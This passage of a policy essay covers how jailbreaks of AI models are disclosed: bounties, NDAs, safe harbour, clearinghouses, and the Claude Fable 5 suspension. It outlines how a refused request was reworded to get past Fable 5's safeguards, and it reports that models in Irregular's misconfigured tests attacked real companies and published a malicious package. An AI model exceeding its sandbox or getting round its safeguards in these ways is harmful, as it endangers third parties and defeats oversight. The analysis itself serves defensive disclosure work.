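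Legal liability may add to the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a company's record of its model's risks might "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer might therefore prefer to leave a report unanswered. As evidence, they note that in April 2026 OpenAI backed a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it later walked back its support. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it cared about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

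OpenAI's challenge limits the company's discretion somewhat, because a prompt either gets all five answers or it doesn't. But someone still has to judge whether each answer is correct and useful, and participants can't see the standard. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed marking scheme for questions about biological weapons could teach people what a correct answer looks like. Anthropic's draft severity scale has public criteria, but only for cybersecurity.

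Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish enough detail for an expert in the field to apply the criteria, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published totals. The expert could work under the same NDA as the participant, so an appeal would reveal the jailbreak to only one more person. That seems a small risk to accept for a check on the company's judgement.

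### Safe harbour

A researcher who asks a model for weapon instructions usually breaks the developer's usage policy, whatever the reason for asking. The company can close the account and may have grounds to sue for breach of contract. Testers also worry about laws against unauthorised computer access, which legislators wrote with break-ins in mind. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith.

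Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour section in 67% of the company policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. But a policy can promise safe harbour and also exclude jailbreaks, and the promise may then not cover researchers who test for them.

The safe harbour in Anthropic's public bounty applies to research "in accordance with this Policy", and jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope. Even for research within scope, Anthropic alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. It promises not to take legal action but does not promise to leave the researcher's account open. Some conditions are also poorly suited to jailbreak research. For instance, researchers must not retain any data they collect, but someone reporting a jailbreak has to keep the model's answer as evidence.

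Meta's wording is stronger. It waives any terms of service that conflict with research its bounty permits, and Meta won't sue over clear accidental or good-faith violations. If someone else sues a researcher who followed the rules, Meta will make it known that it authorised the work. A researcher who only wants to show that a Meta model gives harmful answers gains little from this, because the bounty doesn't cover that kind of finding.

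Participants in xAI's bounty took part at their own risk. The company's published terms limited what they could recover from it to $200 in direct damages.

A tester can have technical permission to test a model without having legal permission. Claude Fable 5's classifiers label red teaming and bug bounty work as high-risk and are meant to block them, so honest testers may need an exemption. Anthropic now offers one through its Cyber Verification Program, whose Defense Access tier is open to individual bounty hunters. The programme adjusts the safeguards on several recent models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, but the usage policy still applies in full. Because testers with this access face different safeguards from ordinary users, they would have to repeat an attack on the standard product to show that it works there.

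A promise from one company does not bind another. Someone who tests Claude through a cloud host and uses a third company's model to write the attacks may need permission from Anthropic, the host and the third company. The third company sees a customer requesting harmful prompts and has no easy way to tell that another company has authorised the test.

### Advice from the UK's security agencies

Soon after OpenAI and Anthropic launched new bounties, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI broadly welcomed such programmes in a joint blog post, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies expected the bounties to help keep safeguards effective after a model's release, encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers practice.

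The agencies advised developers to define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and to deal with weaknesses found in an internal review before inviting outsiders. They also wanted reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing conversations. These tools should save reviewers time, but a shared conversation is another copy of a working jailbreak, so developers should control who can open it and when it expires.

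The post warned that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer needs sound basic security before starting a programme. This work has probably grown, judging by the volume of reports that the Linux maintainers now receive from people using AI tools. Anthropic already reserves the right to close AI-written reports to its software bounty if they are false or only theoretical. The agencies also cautioned that a programme does not automatically make a model safer, because the developer still has to fix what people report.

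The agencies gave no firm advice on confidentiality, so neither side of the dispute over NDAs can claim their support. They listed how public such programmes should be as a question for research, along with what incentives participants need and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used.

### When a cloud grader already has the finding

Suppose OpenAI accepts a researcher into its biology bounty, and the researcher signs the NDA. The researcher's software tries thousands of prompts and sends each answer to a grader hosted by another company. One prompt succeeds on all five questions. That company now has the questions, the prompt and the answers, and may keep them for 30 days. The researcher has shared material covered by the NDA without deciding to.

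Sending a jailbreak prompt to an outside grading service may break the confidentiality agreement, depending on whether using the service counts as disclosure. Confidentiality agreements often allow a party to use suppliers that accept similar duties, but OpenAI's public summary mentions no such exception. Anthropic's software bounty forbids telling a third party about a "discovered" flaw. If a jailbreak programme adopted that wording, a researcher might be allowed to send the prompt once, because the researcher discovers the jailbreak only when the grader returns its score. Sending the same prompt again to measure its success rate would not be allowed.

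On either reading, the NDA doesn't oblige the grader's host to protect the finding, because the host never signed it. The researcher can ask the host to delete everything from a particular account and period without explaining what the records contain. But the host's own classifiers may well flag answers to questions about biological weapons, and hosts often keep flagged material for longer, so the request may not work.

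The most useful step is to tell OpenAI immediately which company holds the records, under which account and for how long. OpenAI could then ask the host to delete them or speed up the fix. But the researcher would be admitting a possible breach of the NDA and might lose $50,000, which gives them a reason to stay silent when OpenAI most needs to know. A clause protecting the reward of anyone who promptly reports an accidental exposure would remove much of that incentive. Openwall likewise requires members to report a leak at once, though they have no bounty at stake.

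The same mistake would cause fewer problems in Anthropic's open cybersecurity programme. Participants sign no NDA and may report a jailbreak to other affected developers, so a grader's copy would not necessarily put them in breach. The copy could still leak, and Anthropic would still want to know about it.

Developers could prevent most such cases by stating in the programme rules which graders participants may use. A ban on automated grading would mainly hurt the most productive testers, because a person can check five answers by hand but not the answers to thousands of attempts. OpenAI could instead let participants grade with its own models and exempt their accounts from enforcement during the test. Only the researcher and the company that has to fix the problem would then see the finding.

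## Telling other developers whose models are affected

A bounty or an embargo usually involves one developer, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models. The other companies can't fix the weakness until they find it themselves or someone tells them.

### How often jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak found on one model transfers if it also works on another. Stanford CRFM says transfer is common among similar general-purpose AI systems but gives no rate. It also says that many researchers who find a flaw tell only one developer or nobody.

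Tests from 2026 show that leading models have similar weaknesses, but they don't directly measure whether a jailbreak found on one model works on another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report universal jailbreaks of two of four leading models, and FAR.AI has found them in models from every leading developer. In both cases, the testers may have needed a different jailbreak for each model. Measuring this would require testing each model's jailbreaks, unchanged, on the other models and counting the successes. A second count, with the prompts reworded for each model, would probably be higher, because a method can still work when its original wording fails.

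Even a low transfer rate would matter to a tester deciding whom to tell. If a jailbreak of one model has a 10% chance of working on each of four others, and these chances are independent, it has a 34% chance of working on at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴). If each chance is 20%, this rises to 59%. In practice, models with similar safeguards are likely to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. A jailbreak would then be less likely to affect any other developer than these figures suggest, but one that did transfer would tend to affect several.

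A tester can check whether a jailbreak transfers by trying it on other models, but each attempt exposes the jailbreak to another company and may need that company's permission. For a severe jailbreak, a few attempts on each of the main competing models should be enough to decide whom to warn. The tester can measure a precise success rate later, when the developers have a fix to test.

### Whether a tester should tell every affected developer

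The argument for telling every affected developer is that each company can repair only its own models. If the tester tells only one, the other companies' models stay vulnerable after the first fix. If the tester then publishes the method, attackers learn it while those companies are still unprepared.

The NDAs in private bounties leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an explicit exception for jailbreaks that transfer between models. Without one, responsibility for warning others arguably passes to the developer that received the jailbreak, because the NDA restricts the researcher and its published wording doesn't prevent the developer from warning competitors.

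Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. The formula for S(t) gives a rough estimate of the added risk, using the same illustrative leak rate of 0.5% a month for each party. Suppose the tester tells five developers instead of one, so that six parties hold the jailbreak instead of two. Over 60 days, the chance of losing the secret rises from 4% to 8% if outsiders rediscover it at 1% a month, and from 20% to 23% if they rediscover it at 10% a month. The added risk seems worth taking if the four extra companies use the chance to fix their models.

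If a company ignores the report, the tester has added to the risk without any benefit. The tester can limit this risk by first sending each company a short notice of the problem's type and severity, and sending the prompt only when someone on the safeguards team replies. Each company needs only a prompt that works on its own model.

Competition makes developers wary of such notices. A company that learns of a rival's unfixed weakness could mention it to customers or regulators, and the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how damaging a report of a bypass can be. A notice doesn't have to name the other affected models, but the recipient can easily test the prompt on them. The recipient's advantage is limited, because a large developer can already red-team its rivals' public models. It also shrinks once the rival has a fix, which is a reason to give every developer the same deadline. As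 with Meltdown and Spectre, the others may then have to wait for the slowest company.

Some developers, including Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention. Most researchers have no such contacts. Researchers also can't identify every affected company. Stanford CRFM points out that businesses build general-purpose models into products without the public knowing.

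It is therefore too much to expect an individual tester to tell every affected developer. It is more reasonable to expect the tester to warn the developers of models on which the jailbreak has worked, as far as any contract allows. If a company doesn't answer, the tester should keep a record of the attempt but needn't make everyone else wait indefinitely.

### Irregular and its four customers

An evaluation company that works for several developers may be the first to learn that their models share a problem. This happened in 2026 to Irregular, a start-up that tests models for cybersecurity risks before release. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its tests.

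The cause was a misconfigured test environment, not a jailbreak, in which someone tricks a model into giving forbidden help. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target and retrieving hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to it.

In one exercise, the fictional company shared a name with a real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several customers treated the real company's site as part of the test and attacked it. Other runs reached organisations unrelated to that name. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and Google's Gemini entered systems at three companies.

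The developers gave dates for the incidents ranging from January to July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates them to May, which is correct only for Google's.

| Developer | When the incidents happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January for one; April or later for three | Its own reviews, in July and August | July 30; September for the January incident |
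| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular, on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Early July | Irregular, in late July | Early August |
| Google | May | Irregular, in late July | September 18 |

OpenAI's disclosure of one problem led Anthropic to discover another at Irregular, a supplier both companies used. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on July 23 Anthropic started searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on July 27. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified it on July 29, eight days after the announcement.

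Without that announcement, the problem might have lasted much longer. The incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search and found it in August while collecting records for METR's independent investigation.

### Who knew about whom

Irregular told its customers quickly. The company said in a statement to Sabin (2026), published in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. It also told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers. OpenAI's post doesn't name those developers, and it is unclear whether Anthropic, Meta and Google were told the same.

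The public learned much more slowly. On August 7, when only three developers had come forward, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already notified Google by then. Later in August, Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google hadn't yet commented. Readers could easily have concluded that only three developers were involved. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had decided the incidents didn't require public disclosure.

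The accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't give the terms of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular was free to name Google. The contracts or the working arrangements under them seem to have been unclear even about the tests. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" over internet access, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. Irregular now wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which suggests its own arrangements for this were inadequate.

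Leaving each customer to make its own announcement also made the events harder to understand. Irregular attributed the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario and called them "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic had reported three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Irregular did not give a total number of incidents. It promised a white paper on safer testing but had not announced a publication date by November 3, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

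UK AISI handled a similar problem differently that summer. Models from two developers had acted outside the limits of the institute's tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute detected this on July 28, told OpenAI on August 3, and by the next day had published an account that named the models and gave the times of detection. OpenAI put the total at 19 events, two of which involved its model. A government body can probably publish such an account more easily than a company that would be reporting on its own customers.

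Irregular could tell each customer about that customer's own incidents without revealing anyone else's secrets. This would be harder with a jailbreak that transfers between models. If an evaluator finds one while testing one developer's model and suspects that it works on another's, warning the second developer may disclose the first one's confidential finding. A contract could let the evaluator warn other customers about a shared weakness without naming the model where it first appeared. It could also set a date after which the evaluator may publish the number of developers affected.

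Developers are considering rules that could make such warnings rarer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they worry evaluators working inside their offices might take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but fewer people would be able to notice that two developers' models had the same weakness. An evaluation company could reduce this problem by having a small, separate team compare serious findings across customers.

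### Existing routes between developers

Anthropic's early proposal, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, describes a "responsible disclosure process" through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The process is modelled on coordinated disclosure in software. Anthropic wrote that it was piloting the process with other developers and promised to share what it learned. It didn't name the other participants or say which risks they had shared.

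The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as a way for developers to share jailbreak data and methods of defence. They would like this to include datasets for making safeguards more robust, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. They also ask members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether members exchange working jailbreaks every week or only general advice now and then.

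An agreement among developers avoids one problem that individual researchers face, because a company can send a finding to the right team at another company. But a company that shares a jailbreak reveals its own weakness to competitors, so it has a reason to wait until it has a fix. Outside researchers also can't rely on the agreement, because they can report to one member but can't check whether it warned the others.

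Outsiders can report more directly through FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released in July 2026. The tool sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's existing process for coordinating with vendors, so a researcher can submit a report once, without knowing whom to contact at each company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC can forward a report to a company that excludes jailbreaks from its own programme, but the company may still decline to act on it. FLARE-AI also doesn't release a researcher from an NDA. It is most useful to someone who hasn't signed one and has found a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

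### Proposals for a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would receive reports of flaws and pass them to every affected party. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors and summarised by Stanford CRFM, proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would do this for all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's 2026 proposal focuses on jailbreaks.

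Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers fill in a standard AI Flaw Report. It would identify the system, give the times of the tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies that the behaviour violated. For flaws in a model's answers, it would also state how often the bad answers appeared. Using the same form for every developer would make it easier to recognise when two reports describe the same weakness. But the form would also put the most dangerous parts of a finding in one document, so the centre would need to remove some of them before forwarding it to parties that didn't need them.

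Removing details matters more because the centre would contact many kinds of organisation. Besides developers, Longpre and colleagues list data providers, hosting services, app makers, distribution platforms and government agencies. An app maker may need to know that a model's safeguards are failing so that it can switch off a feature, but it rarely needs a working prompt. The public would be told after all of these organisations, and the centre would set the length of the embargo for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time.

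Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further on grading and payment.

| Step | Longpre and colleagues | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Standard reports on any type of flaw | Year-round reports on released models, with identity checks |
| Grading | Tags that help set priorities | A shared severity standard, with outside specialists to check the outputs |
| Notice | Every affected party in the supply chain | All affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time |
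| Embargo | The centre sets it and helps settle requests for extensions | Limited, with reasonable time for a fix |
| Publication | Public notice after a delay | Credit and a bounty for the finder, plus statistics for each model |

The statistics would show how often people had found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them, without revealing any method. Customers and policymakers would learn much more from them than from the occasional system card. Readers would need to interpret the counts carefully, though, because models that are popular or carry large rewards attract more testers and therefore more reports.

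Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't give reasons for the identity checks. The checks could help keep malicious users out of a system that handles dangerous material, but they could also deter researchers who fear legal action. Stanford CRFM recommends that developers' own programmes accept anonymous reports. A clearinghouse could also let anyone report anonymously, and require identification only for payment or for access to other people's findings.

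Telling every developer at the same time prevents any company from gaining a head start on its competitors, and the researcher doesn't have to decide who deserves to know first. The clearinghouse could also judge how often vulnerabilities transfer between models better than any single developer could, because it could test each reported vulnerability on all the main models. If it published the results in aggregate, it could supply the transfer rates that are now missing.

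HackerOne supports a central hub. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets argue that the hub could analyse flaws across organisations as well as pass them on. HackerOne helped write the paper by Longpre and colleagues and runs bounty programmes for developers, so it has relevant experience but also a commercial interest in how companies organise reporting.

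### Objections to a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would hold unfixed jailbreaks of many companies' models, which would make it a more attractive target than most developers' own records. The theft from Mozilla's Bugzilla shows how much an intruder can learn from one account with access to such a store. Similar collections already exist, for instance at FAR.AI, but a clearinghouse would add another copy without removing those.

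A better reply is that the clearinghouse could delete each prompt once the affected developers had confirmed their fixes, and keep only the severity, the dates and a short description. This conflicts with another part of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, under which the clearinghouse might host shared datasets for training classifiers. Such datasets need many working examples and are useful for years. Restricting them to jailbreaks that every participating developer had already blocked would reduce the danger, but the examples might still work on open-weight models and on models from companies outside the scheme.

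Funding is another concern, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to pay for the bounties. A body that depends on developers' money might hesitate to give their models bad grades, and the dispute over independent evaluations shows that this worry is realistic. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

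The clearinghouse could protect itself by charging fixed fees, set years in advance, and paying bounties from a common pool, so that no developer could save money by disputing a grade. A published severity standard would also let outside experts notice lenient grading. These measures would not stop a large developer from threatening to leave, so the clearinghouse would be safer with some government or charitable funding as well.

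The hardest problem is that a voluntary clearinghouse can't force a developer to join or to fix anything. In software, CERT/CC can put pressure on a slow vendor by publishing the flaw after 45 days. A clearinghouse couldn't responsibly publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, and developers would know this. It could still announce that a company had left a severe jailbreak unfixed for 45 days. That would put pressure on a developer that markets its models as safe, but perhaps very little on one that ignores vulnerability reports.

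Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect legal liability and regulation to give developers more reason to take part in a clearinghouse, but they also argue that fear of liability leads companies to ignore reports. Both effects are possible. Liability will encourage companies to take part if the law makes it riskier to ignore a report than to have received it. A government could change that balance of risks by requiring developers to respond or by running a clearinghouse itself, but a legal duty may not be enough. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that several jurisdictions already require companies to report AI incidents, yet these rules don't reliably ensure that companies report them or that the rest of the industry learns from them.

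## Telling governments and the public

A government can run or fund a clearinghouse, and it can also act on a jailbreak report it receives directly. In June 2026, US officials learned of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and about a day later Anthropic had to withdraw the model. Very few people outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read the report, and its readers disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

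### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It had notified the US government of the planned release several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers tested the model that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the researchers documented a way past its safeguards and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

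Other reports make this path look less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials may therefore have had more information than Amazon's report provided, although Anthropic understood that they had received only one potential jailbreak.

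Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. The Commerce Department's export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

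In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had already reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had to infer the connection. The two sides could therefore have been arguing about different findings without knowing it.

Anthropic had also shown the report privately to Katie Moussouris for her opinion. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter that Monday calling on the administration to "Free Fable". Moussouris acknowledged that her industry colleagues had not yet read the report.

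Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier against the reported technique. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, set out the administration's case in a post described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails. Because these separate the model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, he thought it hard to call the bypass anything but serious. By his account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls.

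Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other models could also find. It later classed the technique as a breach of its safety margin, one that gave access only to routine defensive work. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

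Moussouris denies that it was a jailbreak. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused one request for help with the code but agreed to a defensive request that was worded differently, and the researchers turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris argues that defenders need this kind of help every day, and that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software.

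Fable 5 had first refused, so this was a jailbreak in the sense that it got help the safeguards were meant to block. The published evidence suggests it was minor, but officials could reasonably worry that a small gap might lead to a larger one.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Semafor, the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials never mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the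 government would treat a similar report about another developer.

### Whether to tell the developer or the government first

Amazon told the developer, Anthropic, first, as coordinated disclosure recommends. But Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Bessent knew of the finding by June 11, so Anthropic had at most two days. Even the Linux kernel's security team, which dislikes embargoes, will hold a finished fix for up to seven days.

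The developer should normally hear about a jailbreak first because only the developer can change the safeguards. It can also reproduce the attack quickly and compare the result with what other models do. A government has a good claim to hear at the same time if attackers are already using the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak gives them something they can't get elsewhere. The government should also hear if the developer refuses to act. Sacks says this happened, but two days is hardly enough to tell a refusal from a disagreement about severity.

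A cloud partner is in an awkward position. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, has invested at least $13 billion in the company and sells services to the government. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often seek its advice on security risks. Such a partner can hardly withhold a known problem when officials ask, but it can tell them when it notified the developer and what the developer replied.

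Amazon's investment also made its warning more credible, because it stood to lose money if the model was shut down. A warning from a competitor would need more checking, and the public doesn't know who the five other callers were.

How the report was delivered may have mattered as much as the order in which people heard it. It reached Bessent through a phone call between two people, neither of whom could reproduce the attack. If Amazon had sent a written report to CAISI with a copy to Anthropic, officials would have had the same warning, their specialists could have tested it, and Anthropic would have known exactly which finding the government meant.

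### Whether the suspension discourages reporting

After June, anyone who reports a jailbreak to the US government has to consider that the report might get a product shut down. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that developers may become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government and may keep more models to themselves. A cloud host may hesitate to report a jailbreak because it would lose revenue and anger a partner. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". Competitors, by contrast, may report weak findings in the hope of a suspension.

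There is little evidence yet of what people have done. Anthropic responded by promising the government more information and by opening its programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks. But it did so while negotiating the return of its most important product, so its response doesn't show what a developer would choose under less pressure. Comparing the number and severity of reports before and after June would be a better test.

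Independent researchers can also announce a jailbreak and keep the method secret. The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator did this in July, when he claimed a universal jailbreak but withheld it. In June, by contrast, he had claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and published what he described as its internal instructions, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems.

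Withholding the prompt keeps it from attackers, but it also prevents others from checking the claim. The developer can't fix the weakness unless the researcher shares the prompt privately. A trusted tester could solve much of this problem by running the prompt on agreed questions and publishing only the result. The researcher would get credit for a confirmed finding, and only one more party would have the prompt.

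### The case for telling governments early

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA set up a standing process for jailbreak incidents. The agencies would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, test it on other developers' models and grade its severity. They would then share their findings across the government and authorise public disclosure in a form that limits the risk. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

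Under this proposal, the government's response would depend on the assessed risk and could range from a patch for one jailbreak, to identity checks on users, to a complete loss of public access. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers were likely to target. A developer can't protect those systems alone, which is a strong reason to tell officials about a severe jailbreak before a fix exists.

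Reproducing the attack is important because most reported jailbreaks are probably minor. Suppose that 5% are severe, and that officials who rely on a verbal description recognise 90% of those but also mistake 20% of the minor ones for severe. Only about 19% of the jailbreaks they treat as severe will be severe (0.045 / 0.235). If testing cuts that error rate from 20% to 2%, the figure rises to about 70% (0.045 / 0.064). These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a government that rarely misses a real danger can still overreact often.

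The US already has a clearinghouse, which President Trump ordered on June 2, a week before Fable 5's release. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", validate them and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and companies take part voluntarily.

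The clearinghouse began work in July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities. The law firm Steptoe says that reports arrive through VINCE, a web platform operated with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and that reporters can remain anonymous. CERT/CC belongs to the same institute, so a jailbreak submitted through FLARE-AI might enter the same system.

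It is unclear whether Gold Eagle would act on a jailbreak. Its remit does cover a flaw that a jailbroken model finds in someone else's software, and a red team could report that flaw without including the jailbreak. Steptoe says VINCE publishes reported vulnerabilities and suggested fixes. That is normal for software, but the clearinghouse would need a different rule for jailbreak prompts.

Anthropic's commitments of June 30 partly fill this gap. Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials and share any new safeguards for the government to test. It also promised to join the clearinghouse and to let officials see its threat intelligence reports before publication. Because Anthropic would investigate first, officials should receive an assessment along with the finding, which would have been useful in June. But Anthropic set no deadline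 and did not define "significant". It could fix both problems by promising, for example, to report every jailbreak above a set level on its severity scale within 72 hours.

### Objections to early notice

The Fable 5 suspension shows how much an overreaction can harm people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A standing process should make such decisions better informed, but CNAS accepts that the government would still make them. An administration with other reasons to act against a company could still use a minor jailbreak as its justification.

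A second worry is that the government might exploit the finding. The NSA protects US systems but also gathers foreign intelligence, and a way to unlock a model's hacking skills could help with that work. The agency helps direct the clearinghouse and would jointly run the process CNAS proposes. Its expertise is a good reason to include it, but a developer may not want to hand over a jailbreak without knowing how the agency will use it.

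The June 2 order offers a partial model for such terms. When developers give the government early access to unreleased models, the order subjects that access to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, use and nondisclosure. The clause creating the clearinghouse contains no similar protections. The government could extend these protections to jailbreak reports and limit the use of those reports to testing and defence.

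Telling the government also means more people hold the finding. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted after Gold Eagle's launch that it was unclear how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive information. Six officials share responsibility for it. If each of their offices received a jailbreak previously known only to the finder and developer, the chance of losing the secret within 60 days would rise from about 4% to about 10%. This estimate uses the earlier illustrative monthly rates of 0.5% for each holder and 1% for rediscovery.

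Most of those offices don't need the prompt. One technical team could hold it and tell the others how severe the jailbreak is, which models it affects and what kind of attack it makes easier. Bessent, for instance, needed to know whether banks were in danger, which he could have learned without the prompt.

### Legal duties to report

China and the EU have binding rules on reporting vulnerabilities or incidents, but these rules fit jailbreaks poorly.

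China's 2021 rules on flaws in network products require a product's provider to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They also forbid people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the provider. The rules apply to hardware and software, so they could well cover a flaw in a chatbot's servers. It is much less certain that they cover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a forbidden question. If they did cover jailbreaks, a researcher in China could warn an American developer about a jailbreak of its model, but could not send the unpublished details to an American clearinghouse.

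The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. These duties apply from September 11, 2026. A jailbreak that only testers have used would not trigger them. The act covers online services only when they are part of a product, such as the servers an app depends on, so a chatbot used through a website may fall outside it.

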